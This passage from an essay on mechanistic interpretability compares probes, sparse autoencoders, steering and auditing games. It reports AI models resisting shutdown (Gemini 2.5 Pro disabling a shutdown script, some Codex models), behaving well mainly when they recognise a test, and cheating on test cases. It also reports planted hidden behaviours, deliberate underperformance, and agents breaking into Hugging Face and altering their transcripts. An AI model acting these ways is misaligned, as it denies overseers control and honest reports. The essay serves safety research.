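2. **Run the cheap methods before the elaborate ones.** These include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, training a plain probe and fine-tuning. They deserve as much tuning as the new method.
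3. **Test on a shifted distribution.** The final test should differ from the training data in ways that a real user would meet, such as new wording or another language.
4. **Keep the investigators blind.** People or AI agents who search for a flaw should not know what it is or how anyone planted it.

A case from Nanda's team shows why researchers should try simpler methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, where it had to enter a command to get each new problem. The researchers told it that entering the command again would lead to its shutdown before it had finished the set. They also gave it access to the shutdown script, which it sometimes disabled, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation.

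The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was simply confused. It could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This change tested the explanation as directly as an ablation would have, and the team never needed the resource-intensive methods that use a model's internals. But the explanation may not hold for every model. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

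### Detecting a concept that researchers already have in mind

Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to do especially well on data that differed from the training data. A plain linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it has many ways to learn accidental patterns, whereas a probe that uses a few readable features should have to rely on the concept itself.

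The probes were trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, some of which included jailbreaks. The shifted test had 3,850 prompts from other collections, including two jailbreaks absent from the training set. It also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as one that asked the model only to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score was the chance that a probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

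The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the shifted test prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 SAE features fit the training data well but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the shifted prompts. The researchers had expected the opposite. Giving the SAE extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On ordinary test data, it scored only 0.002 below a probe on the original activations. On the shifted data it scored 0.048 below, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases, a loss that researchers would have missed if they had tested only on ordinary data.

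The result could mean that the SAE failed to learn the right directions. It could also mean that harmful intent is a fuzzy mixture of many concepts, which a few features from even a perfect dictionary would not capture. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which tool to use than about whether SAE features are real.

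One task could also have been an unlucky choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They asked how much a researcher with five ordinary kinds of probe would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the best probe on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. If they had picked it by its test score, adding SAE probes could never have lowered the result, because the best of six scores is always at least as high as the best of five.

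With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, or mislabelled up to half of the training examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

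They often did worse on shifted data too. One feature, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 at recognising English sentences that contained the phrase, but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

The strength of the baseline made a large difference. When every probe read only the last token of a prompt, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the SAE probes use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, as Anthropic had done in an earlier study that favoured SAEs, and the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to read the whole prompt. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win, but each promising result disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative.

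SAEs did help both groups find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at detecting harmless prompts, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature could often tell AI-written text from human text, because the AI text in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe could have revealed the same fault, since the one they ran over 2.8 million tokens of other text responded most strongly to punctuation.

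### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering with them, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Detection requires only that the information is present in the activations, while steering also requires a direction that affects what the model does. Most methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

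A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while any 0 makes the overall score 0, so a method can't succeed by filling the response with the concept and ignoring the instruction.

| Method | Detection (guessing gives 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
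|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best methods without using the model's activations, which suggests that many of the examples were easy to recognise from their vocabulary. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered very poorly, so a direction that indicates a concept need not control it. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples likewise made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

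The concepts came from automatically written labels for SAE features, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' bad result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling features with the topic tags that users give their questions on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag. Steering with the best matches came close to LoRA's score on several forums, though it remained below prompting.

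This shows that the features could do much more than they appeared to under the original labels. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each analysis, so their result shows how well an SAE's best features can steer. The SAE may not have a good feature for the particular concept a user needs. They also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Steering is more likely to be worth the effort when an instruction would not work.

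### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour before its release in 2025, the model's measured rate of misalignment was 0%. But it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, so it could have been behaving well only in tests. Telling a model that it is not in a test might only make it more suspicious, so steering had a chance to work better than prompting here.

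Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The simplest way to do this needs only pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that tells the model it is in a test and one that tells it that it is talking to a real user. The researchers subtract one activation from the other to get a direction, and then subtract that direction from the residual stream during the safety tests:

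v = h(test) − h(real user)

h_new = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. Nanda's team reports that subtracting this direction raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%. The model also mentioned less often that it might be in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that misaligned behaviour increased only in some cases and that even then the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

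*Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Anthropic steered with both SAE features and simple directions derived from contrasting prompts. The SAE features did not work better. Nanda's team considers this telling because researchers had worked on SAEs for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for abstract concepts.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave with real users, because the direction may have contained more than awareness of tests. If it also included something like caution, subtracting the direction could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help rule out general damage, but not this possibility. A more specific control would be to subtract the direction in conversations the model already takes to be real. If harmful behaviour increased there too, the loss of test awareness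 could not explain the increase.

Still, this is probably the clearest practical success so far for working with a model's internals. The ordinary tests had stopped giving useful information. The obvious alternative is to write more realistic tests, but that takes a lot of work and may fail as models get better at recognizing artificial scenarios. The intervention gave Anthropic a second measurement with different weaknesses.

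### Searching for a flaw that someone has planted

In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a concept. An auditing game is closer to a real safety investigation because the investigators don't know what they are looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025, using the model that secretly exploits errors in reward models. Four teams looked for the model's objective without knowing how the model had acquired it, and three found it. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of its training data.

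The game showed that people can find a hidden objective, but it can't show how much interpretability contributed. The three successful teams had access to both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. The data included documents describing the errors, so a good search could reveal much about the objective without interpretability, as it did in the later test of natural language autoencoders.

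Human games are hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a public copy of the model so that others could test new methods on it. A single model is a narrow test, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the model from disclosing the behaviour.

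The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the target's internals. They made the target continue plain text, write the user's next message or finish an answer that someone else had started. A second model supplied many varied inputs for each tool, and without these inputs the same techniques were no better than chat.

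Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest targets. The table gives their average effect compared with chat alone.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

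Testing only on the first kind of target would have suggested that these tools work. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Predicting how well an audit would work on a real model therefore requires guessing which kind of target the model resembles. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow training used to plant flaws can leave traces in a small part of the model.

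Results on individual behaviours are more informative than the averages. One target was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two methods that don't use the model's internals. Another target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No tool that uses internals helped, but when the agent made the target write user messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

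A tool can find the right evidence and still not help the agent using it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the test cases. The SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Another tool steered targets towards honesty, but they often confessed to flaws they didn't have. The agent wasted effort on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A poor result may therefore partly reflect the agent's limits, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same features.

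The comparison also depends on how readily the target models talk about their flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model with a planted bias mentions that bias and how often an auditor finds it without tools that inspect the model's internals. Prompting will therefore look strong if a benchmark's targets readily talk about their flaws, and weak if their makers have trained them not to. A benchmark should include both kinds of target and report the results for each separately.

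Internal access has been an advantage in some games. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. Such a model gives ordinary wrong answers, so its text may contain little evidence that the errors are deliberate.

### What fixed tasks can miss

The strongest tasks for comparing methods have known answers, so they don't test a discovery tool where it is most valuable, on questions nobody can yet answer. Nanda came to see SAEs as most useful for such questions, although his team had found them worse than probes and steering vectors when a researcher already knew which concept to study. If a tool revealed five real and unexpected problems in a company's model, its score on a benchmark with 14 planted behaviours would not reflect any of them.

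This justifies a different measurement, but the tool should still be compared with simpler methods. Two groups, one with the tool and one without, could examine the same thousand puzzling transcripts from a real model. Each would list its explanations, and a third group would test them by changing prompts or retraining the model. The score would be the number of confirmed, previously unknown explanations per hour of work. The group without the tool should have a language model to read the transcripts, because that is what a company would otherwise use.

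Other alignment researchers object more broadly that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have named a useful proxy task for Newton's mechanics in advance. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should work this way, but advises most to explore for a limited period, often about two weeks, and then look for a measurable task on which their new insight helps. Two weeks may be too short to distinguish a correct idea that develops slowly from a dead end.

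The simpler methods may not keep working. The shutdown case was easy because the model wrote down its confusion in plain words. Changes in training could make written reasoning less informative, and future models may do much of their reasoning in lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. An internal method that works less well today than reading the model's reasoning might then be the only one left. Researchers can prepare for this by running each comparison with and without the written reasoning. An internal method that clearly outperforms the simpler ones only when the written reasoning is removed would be worth maintaining as a backup.

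Outperforming other methods on a task also doesn't prove that anyone understands the model. The linear probe for harmful intent was almost perfect, but it didn't show how Gemma represents intent or whether Gemma uses the direction the probe found. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 needed to know only that two prompts produced different activations. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, these results count as useful engineering with little understanding behind it.

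An explanation can also be correct without being useful. Even a good explanation of how a network does clock arithmetic would not make its answers more accurate if they are already almost always right. A practical task can show whether an explanation is useful, but predicting new cases is a better test of whether it is correct.

### Which wins would count as progress

A few isolated wins are weak evidence that a method is useful. If researchers try a useless method on 100 tasks and count any result with a 5% chance of arising by luck as a win, they should expect about five wins. Wins are more convincing when someone else chose the tasks and when they hold up after a serious attempt to improve the baselines. By that standard, SAEs have a poor record on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE and found no significant improvement from older to newer designs under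 ordinary conditions.

An internal tool doesn't have to beat prompting by itself, because anyone who can read a model's activations can also talk to it. The better measure is

added value = success with all tools − success with all tools except the new one

Suppose prompting tools find 58% of planted flaws and an internal tool finds 35%. If the internal tool finds only flaws that prompting also finds, it adds nothing. If the two succeed independently, together they find 1 − 0.42 × 0.65, or about 73%, so the internal tool adds about 15 points. AuditBench mostly gave its agent one extra tool at a time, so we can't tell from its averages which case is closer to the truth.

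In a convincing demonstration, a team with no stake in the result would build perhaps 50 target models. The team would plant flaws in several ways, include some flaws that arose in ordinary training, and leave ten models unaltered. Two equally capable groups of investigators would get the same prompting tools, training data and time, and one group would also get tools for examining the models' internals. For each model, investigators would have to name one flaw or report that there was none, since a real audit would be impractical with nine false leads for every correct one. They would also predict new situations in which the flaw should appear.

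Progress would mean that investigators with interpretability tools found more flaws than those without them, and raised no more false alarms, especially in models that had learned not to talk about their flaws. This advantage should remain when the experimenters hide the models' written reasoning and when they repeat the experiment with a different family of models. If the investigators with these tools also better predicted how the models behave in new situations, that would be evidence that the tools are useful and also improve understanding. A gain of two or three points on the easiest targets would not justify training a dictionary for every new model.

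## Judging the progress of the whole field

A fair contest can show whether one tool is useful, but nobody can run one for every paper. A field can also produce many useful tools without getting nearer to its original aim. It therefore helps to judge mechanistic interpretability as a whole against what its researchers set out to do. They wrote lists of problems they wanted solved, and in one case set a target date.

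### Three lists of open problems

In December 2022, Neel Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, written mainly for newcomers looking for a project. Sharkey and colleagues, from more than a dozen organisations, reviewed the field's open problems in 2025, and Barez and colleagues ended their November 2026 survey with seven more problems. The table tracks progress on seven problems from the first two lists. The verdicts are judgements, because the lists rarely specified what would count as a solution.

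| Problem | List | State in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain small networks trained on algorithms | Nanda, 2022 | Researchers can explain clock arithmetic almost completely, but not a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number | Solved in the easiest cases |
| Automate the search for circuits | Nanda, 2022 | Several methods work, but they can return different circuits for one task | Solved, then replaced by a harder question |
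| Find the features that language models store in superposition | Nanda, 2022 | Sparse autoencoders find many readable features, but nobody can show that the model computes with them | Reworded |
| Work out what single neurons in language models do | Nanda, 2022 | Many researchers left neurons for sparse autoencoders, and some returned in 2026 | Dropped, then revived |
| Explain agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as game players | Nanda, 2022 | A few groups continued, but most of the field moved to language models | Mostly dropped |
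| Check methods against known answers | Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks exist, but some give worse answers higher scores | Open, with progress |
| Use mechanisms to predict behaviour in new situations | Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | There are single successes, but no tool does it dependably | Open |

Work on the first problem shows how the field can build on its own results. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied similar networks and described a different mechanism. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to turn the explanations into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. Their own explanation, which drew on both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained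 on one group of permutations. The question was specific enough for researchers to compare rival explanations, and the proofs gave them a way to rank those explanations.

Counting solved problems would overstate the field's progress. Nanda graded his problems by difficulty, and beginners took the easy ones. If researchers solved 90 of 100 easy problems and none of 10 hard ones, they would have solved 82% of the list but might be no closer to explaining a large model.

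Rewording a question is harder to score, because it can be either progress or retreat. Researchers studying superposition first asked how to find a model's features. After they found that dictionaries change with the random seed and that general features develop gaps, they began asking whether a single correct set of features exists at all, which Barez and colleagues call the ontology question. That change is progress, because experiments exposed an assumption in the old question. Replacing "explain the whole model" with "explain enough to help with safety" may be wise, but it lowers the standard without answering the original question.

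A problem's appearance on several lists is also weaker evidence of its importance than it seems, because the lists share authors. Nanda wrote the first and helped write the second, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI worked on the second and third. The newest list is most informative where it differs from the others. In it, Barez and colleagues ask when mechanistic understanding is necessary and whether success on a proxy task is evidence of success at the goal it stands for. Nanda recommended 200 projects in 2022 without first settling either question.

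### A target for 2027

The field's early aim was to recover a transformer's computations in detail, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Elhage and colleagues described this aim in a 2021 paper, quoted by testingthewaters, and hoped it would help researchers explain known safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. Researchers have begun to do the first two. They traced Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian answers to faulty training examples, and found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They have not had comparable success in anticipating the problems of future models.

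Amodei was unusual in setting a date. In April 2025 he wrote that Anthropic's goal was to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that researchers would have a true "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035. This check-up would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of faults, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerabilities to jailbreaks. People sometimes confuse his personal forecast with the company's 2027 goal.

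Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most", and a tool could satisfy one without the other. Suppose that 100 out of a million transcripts contain a real problem, and a monitor catches 60 of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It detects most problems, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 168 is real. Few companies would call that reliable. A fair score would take every serious fault found in a company's models over a year, by whatever means, and count how many the interpretability tools had flagged beforehand. It would also count the hours investigators had spent on false alarms.

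Nobody has published a score like that, but the available results fall well short of the target. On the planted flaws in AuditBench, tools that use a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) is the nearest thing to a progress report from Anthropic. It says that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that the resulting tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

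A tool that reliably detected most problems would surely be a candidate for that role. With less than a month of 2026 left, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal if "by 2027" meant the start of the year. If it meant the end, Anthropic has a year left, and its new priorities are closer to this goal than its old ones were. Detecting problems never required a complete description of a model's features. Amodei guessed that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts, so by that older measure, the roughly 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3% of the total.

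### Why two leading teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's team announced its change first, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Nanda, Smith and six colleagues wrote that over the previous year they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving particular safety problems, using proxy tasks to measure their progress. They thought that near-complete explanation was still far out of reach, and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete knowledge of models. They also thought that extremely capable AI might arrive fairly soon, which favours work that can help today's models and their near successors. They had cut back their work on sparse autoencoders because the method did not seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

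They acknowledged that the new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, which matters when judging the field's progress. If the same people succeed by reading a model's written reasoning, that shows their skills are valuable but not that taking networks apart works.

Anthropic's reasons have more to do with growing demand for interpretability work. Lindsey describes the old agenda as fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. That has proven difficult, and over the past year the team has turned towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may put less of their thinking into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor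 than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking", a natural question for people who study activations. The team still does some basic science on how models think and how training generalises.

The largest such incident shows both the demand for interpretability and how little the field has met it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from the evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's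 own. The agents had looked into ways of altering their transcripts, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Evidence from activations would have been a useful check, but METR could not even query the main model, so nobody outside OpenAI could have collected any.

But the incident isn't a clear argument for looking inside models, because OpenAI stated that its ordinary monitor, which reads written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The case for internal monitors depends on Lindsey's claim that written reasoning is becoming less informative, and on whether internal monitors work on agents' long tasks. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which include such tasks.

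The two announcements are not independent verdicts on the ambitious aim. Lindsey gave feedback on drafts of the DeepMind post, whose leading example was his own team's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he and Nanda had both signed the 2025 list of open problems. Both also work for companies that release new models every few months and need to know whether those models are safe. Their decisions are good evidence of what such a company finds useful now, but weaker evidence of what a research programme could achieve in fifteen years.

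### Was the ambitious aim a mistake?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that no one can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to grasp. They preferred to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activation that correspond to whole concepts. When DeepMind announced its change, Hendrycks replied that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, and he blamed the field's deference to a few admired people for keeping one approach dominant for so long.

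Much of the record supports his view. Explanations in terms of neurons become too long to read as models grow, and in the audit of Sonnet 4.5, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than directions from contrasting prompts. Both findings are roughly what a believer in top-down methods would expect.

Hendrycks's argument about compression counts against a complete explanation that fits in one person's head, but a safety team may need only the part that concerns one fault. Not every useful result came from top-down work, either. A tool produced the text that pointed to Russian in Opus 4.6, although nobody had specified what the tool should find. Leaving a topic off a list shows that Hendrycks had early doubts, but it is a weak forecast because it doesn't specify a date or any result that he expected to fail.

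Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has almost the opposite worry. He thinks asking how each project will be useful discourages the curiosity behind important science. He fears that people in much of AI safety no longer aim to solve the central problem and settle for small reductions in risk, although he considers DeepMind's new approach more principled than most of the work he was criticising. Others replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps, and that curiosity had also produced the AI systems that everyone was now worried about. Ngo answered the second point by saying that early AI researchers had wanted to understand thinking, and that deep learning took over when the field set this goal aside to pursue measurable scores.

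Some of the best evidence for Ngo comes from the DeepMind post itself. The post argues for proxy tasks using an intervention from Lindsey's team, which doesn't organise its research around such tasks. It also describes the team as unusually successful at exploratory work. The team typically picks an interesting behaviour and tries anything that might explain it. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking an insight at the end, but not especially helpful for reaching it.

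Ngo's argument can be used to defend bad ideas as well as good ones. Newton spent decades on alchemy, presumably with as much curiosity as he brought to mechanics. Researchers doing open-ended work need some way to notice that they have stopped learning, which Nanda's team lacked in its early work on sparse autoencoders. Testing a prediction about a model's behavior on an unfamiliar prompt would be enough, and it would not require anyone to name a use for the work.

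Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim of full understanding within days of DeepMind's announcement. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He expected full understanding to matter most when two explanations, such as an honest mistake and deliberate deception, fit the same visible behaviour. He also pointed out that circuits were getting simpler and more faithful.

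Gao is right about the direction, as his team's much smaller circuits show. But the method still has far to go, because it has so far worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. If the limit is 30 million, it will reach a trillion in about 15 years if it doubles every year, or about four and a half if it grows tenfold every year. Nobody has measured the rate, which depends heavily on how much of the work AI agents can do. Even at a trillion weights, the explanations might cover only networks trained to be readable.

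The DeepMind team thinks that too many people choose projects for their beauty, so the next researcher to join the field should probably do something practical. The team does not claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and it cannot rule out that such work will succeed with more time and money. Its members disagree about how much basic science the field needs.

This kind of argument gets weaker as people act on it. It may well have been right in December 2025, when reverse-engineering still had most of the field's prestige. A year later, Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction, and the next researcher might now add more by joining the groups that still pursue complete explanations. The two companies' teams had a sound reason to switch, because other work looked better. But neither pursued the ambitious programme until it failed a fixed test, so their moves leave the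 scientific question open.

### Papers and publicity

The number of papers is a poor measure of the field's progress. It reflects how many people are working and how easily they can publish, and AI agents have made both the experiments and the writing easier. Papers also share assumptions, so they aren't fully independent evidence. If a hundred papers use sparse autoencoders and the features turn out to be partly artefacts of training, all hundred lose value. It is also hard to decide what to count. Much influential work appears on company websites without formal review, and Barez and colleagues use different colours in their survey to distinguish it from formally published papers. Counting only reviewed work would leave out much of Anthropic's research, while counting everything would give a blog post the same weight as a three-year project.

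Attention is no better a measure of progress. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the essay arguing that networks are already clean a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year, when Cammarata and his colleagues were still planning to publish their technical results on modern language models. The essay also followed a summer of incidents with AI agents that had left the industry eager for better oversight, so the excitement partly reflected a desire for good news. OpenAI was discussing a possible acquisition of or partnership with Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. A company can have good commercial reasons for such an interest even if the hypothesis is false.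 Meanwhile, testingthewaters's sensible objection that ordinary text may never trigger the behaviour people worry about had a score of 7 and no comments on the forum LessWrong.

### Questions to ask of a new paper

Calls for stricter standards have increased in 2026. Barez et al. cite work that calls for claims to be both falsifiable and reproducible, including papers from this year by Lee et al., Orgad et al. and Biderman et al. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong, and reproducible if other people who repeat the work get the same result. The same work also calls for interpretability to be more useful for evaluating models and in other applications.

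1. What result would have shown the claim to be wrong, and did the researchers commit to it before they looked? "This feature is involved in deception" rules out almost nothing. "Suppressing this feature will halve the rate of false statements on these 200 prompts" could fail tomorrow.
2. How many attempts lie behind each example? Lindsey and colleagues admitted that their attribution graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of prompts. At that rate, ten good examples stand for about 40 attempts. Without such a figure, readers can't tell a dependable method from a lucky one.
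3. Can outsiders repeat it? Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several natural language autoencoders for open models, and other groups soon measured how often the explanations were false. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Opus 4.6.
4. Would another careful team get a similar answer after making its own choices? Rerunning the same code checks for mistakes and little else. The 87% faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit was a correct calculation, but it changed considerably with the type of ablation and the way of averaging.
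5. What can someone who has read the paper predict that they couldn't predict before? If the answer is nothing, the explanation may still be true, but there is no way to tell.
6. Does the summary claim more than the experiment tested? A common slip is to write "the circuit for addition" after testing one wording of one kind of sum.
7. Which older problem does the result move? A paper that improves a score nobody has connected to an open problem may only have improved the score.

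Not every paper has to do well on all seven. An early exploration can reasonably fail the fourth and fifth if its authors present it as one. But if a paper fails the first, meeting the others adds little, because repeating an experiment that could not have counted against a claim adds no support for it.

A disappointing result can contribute a lot to the field's progress. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help to predict the effects of changing a prompt. The tools could have done better than the methods they were compared with, but they did worse. In a count of publications, this paper is equal to one announcing a new kind of sparse autoencoder, but its result bears directly on whether researchers can use a model's mechanisms to predict what it will do.
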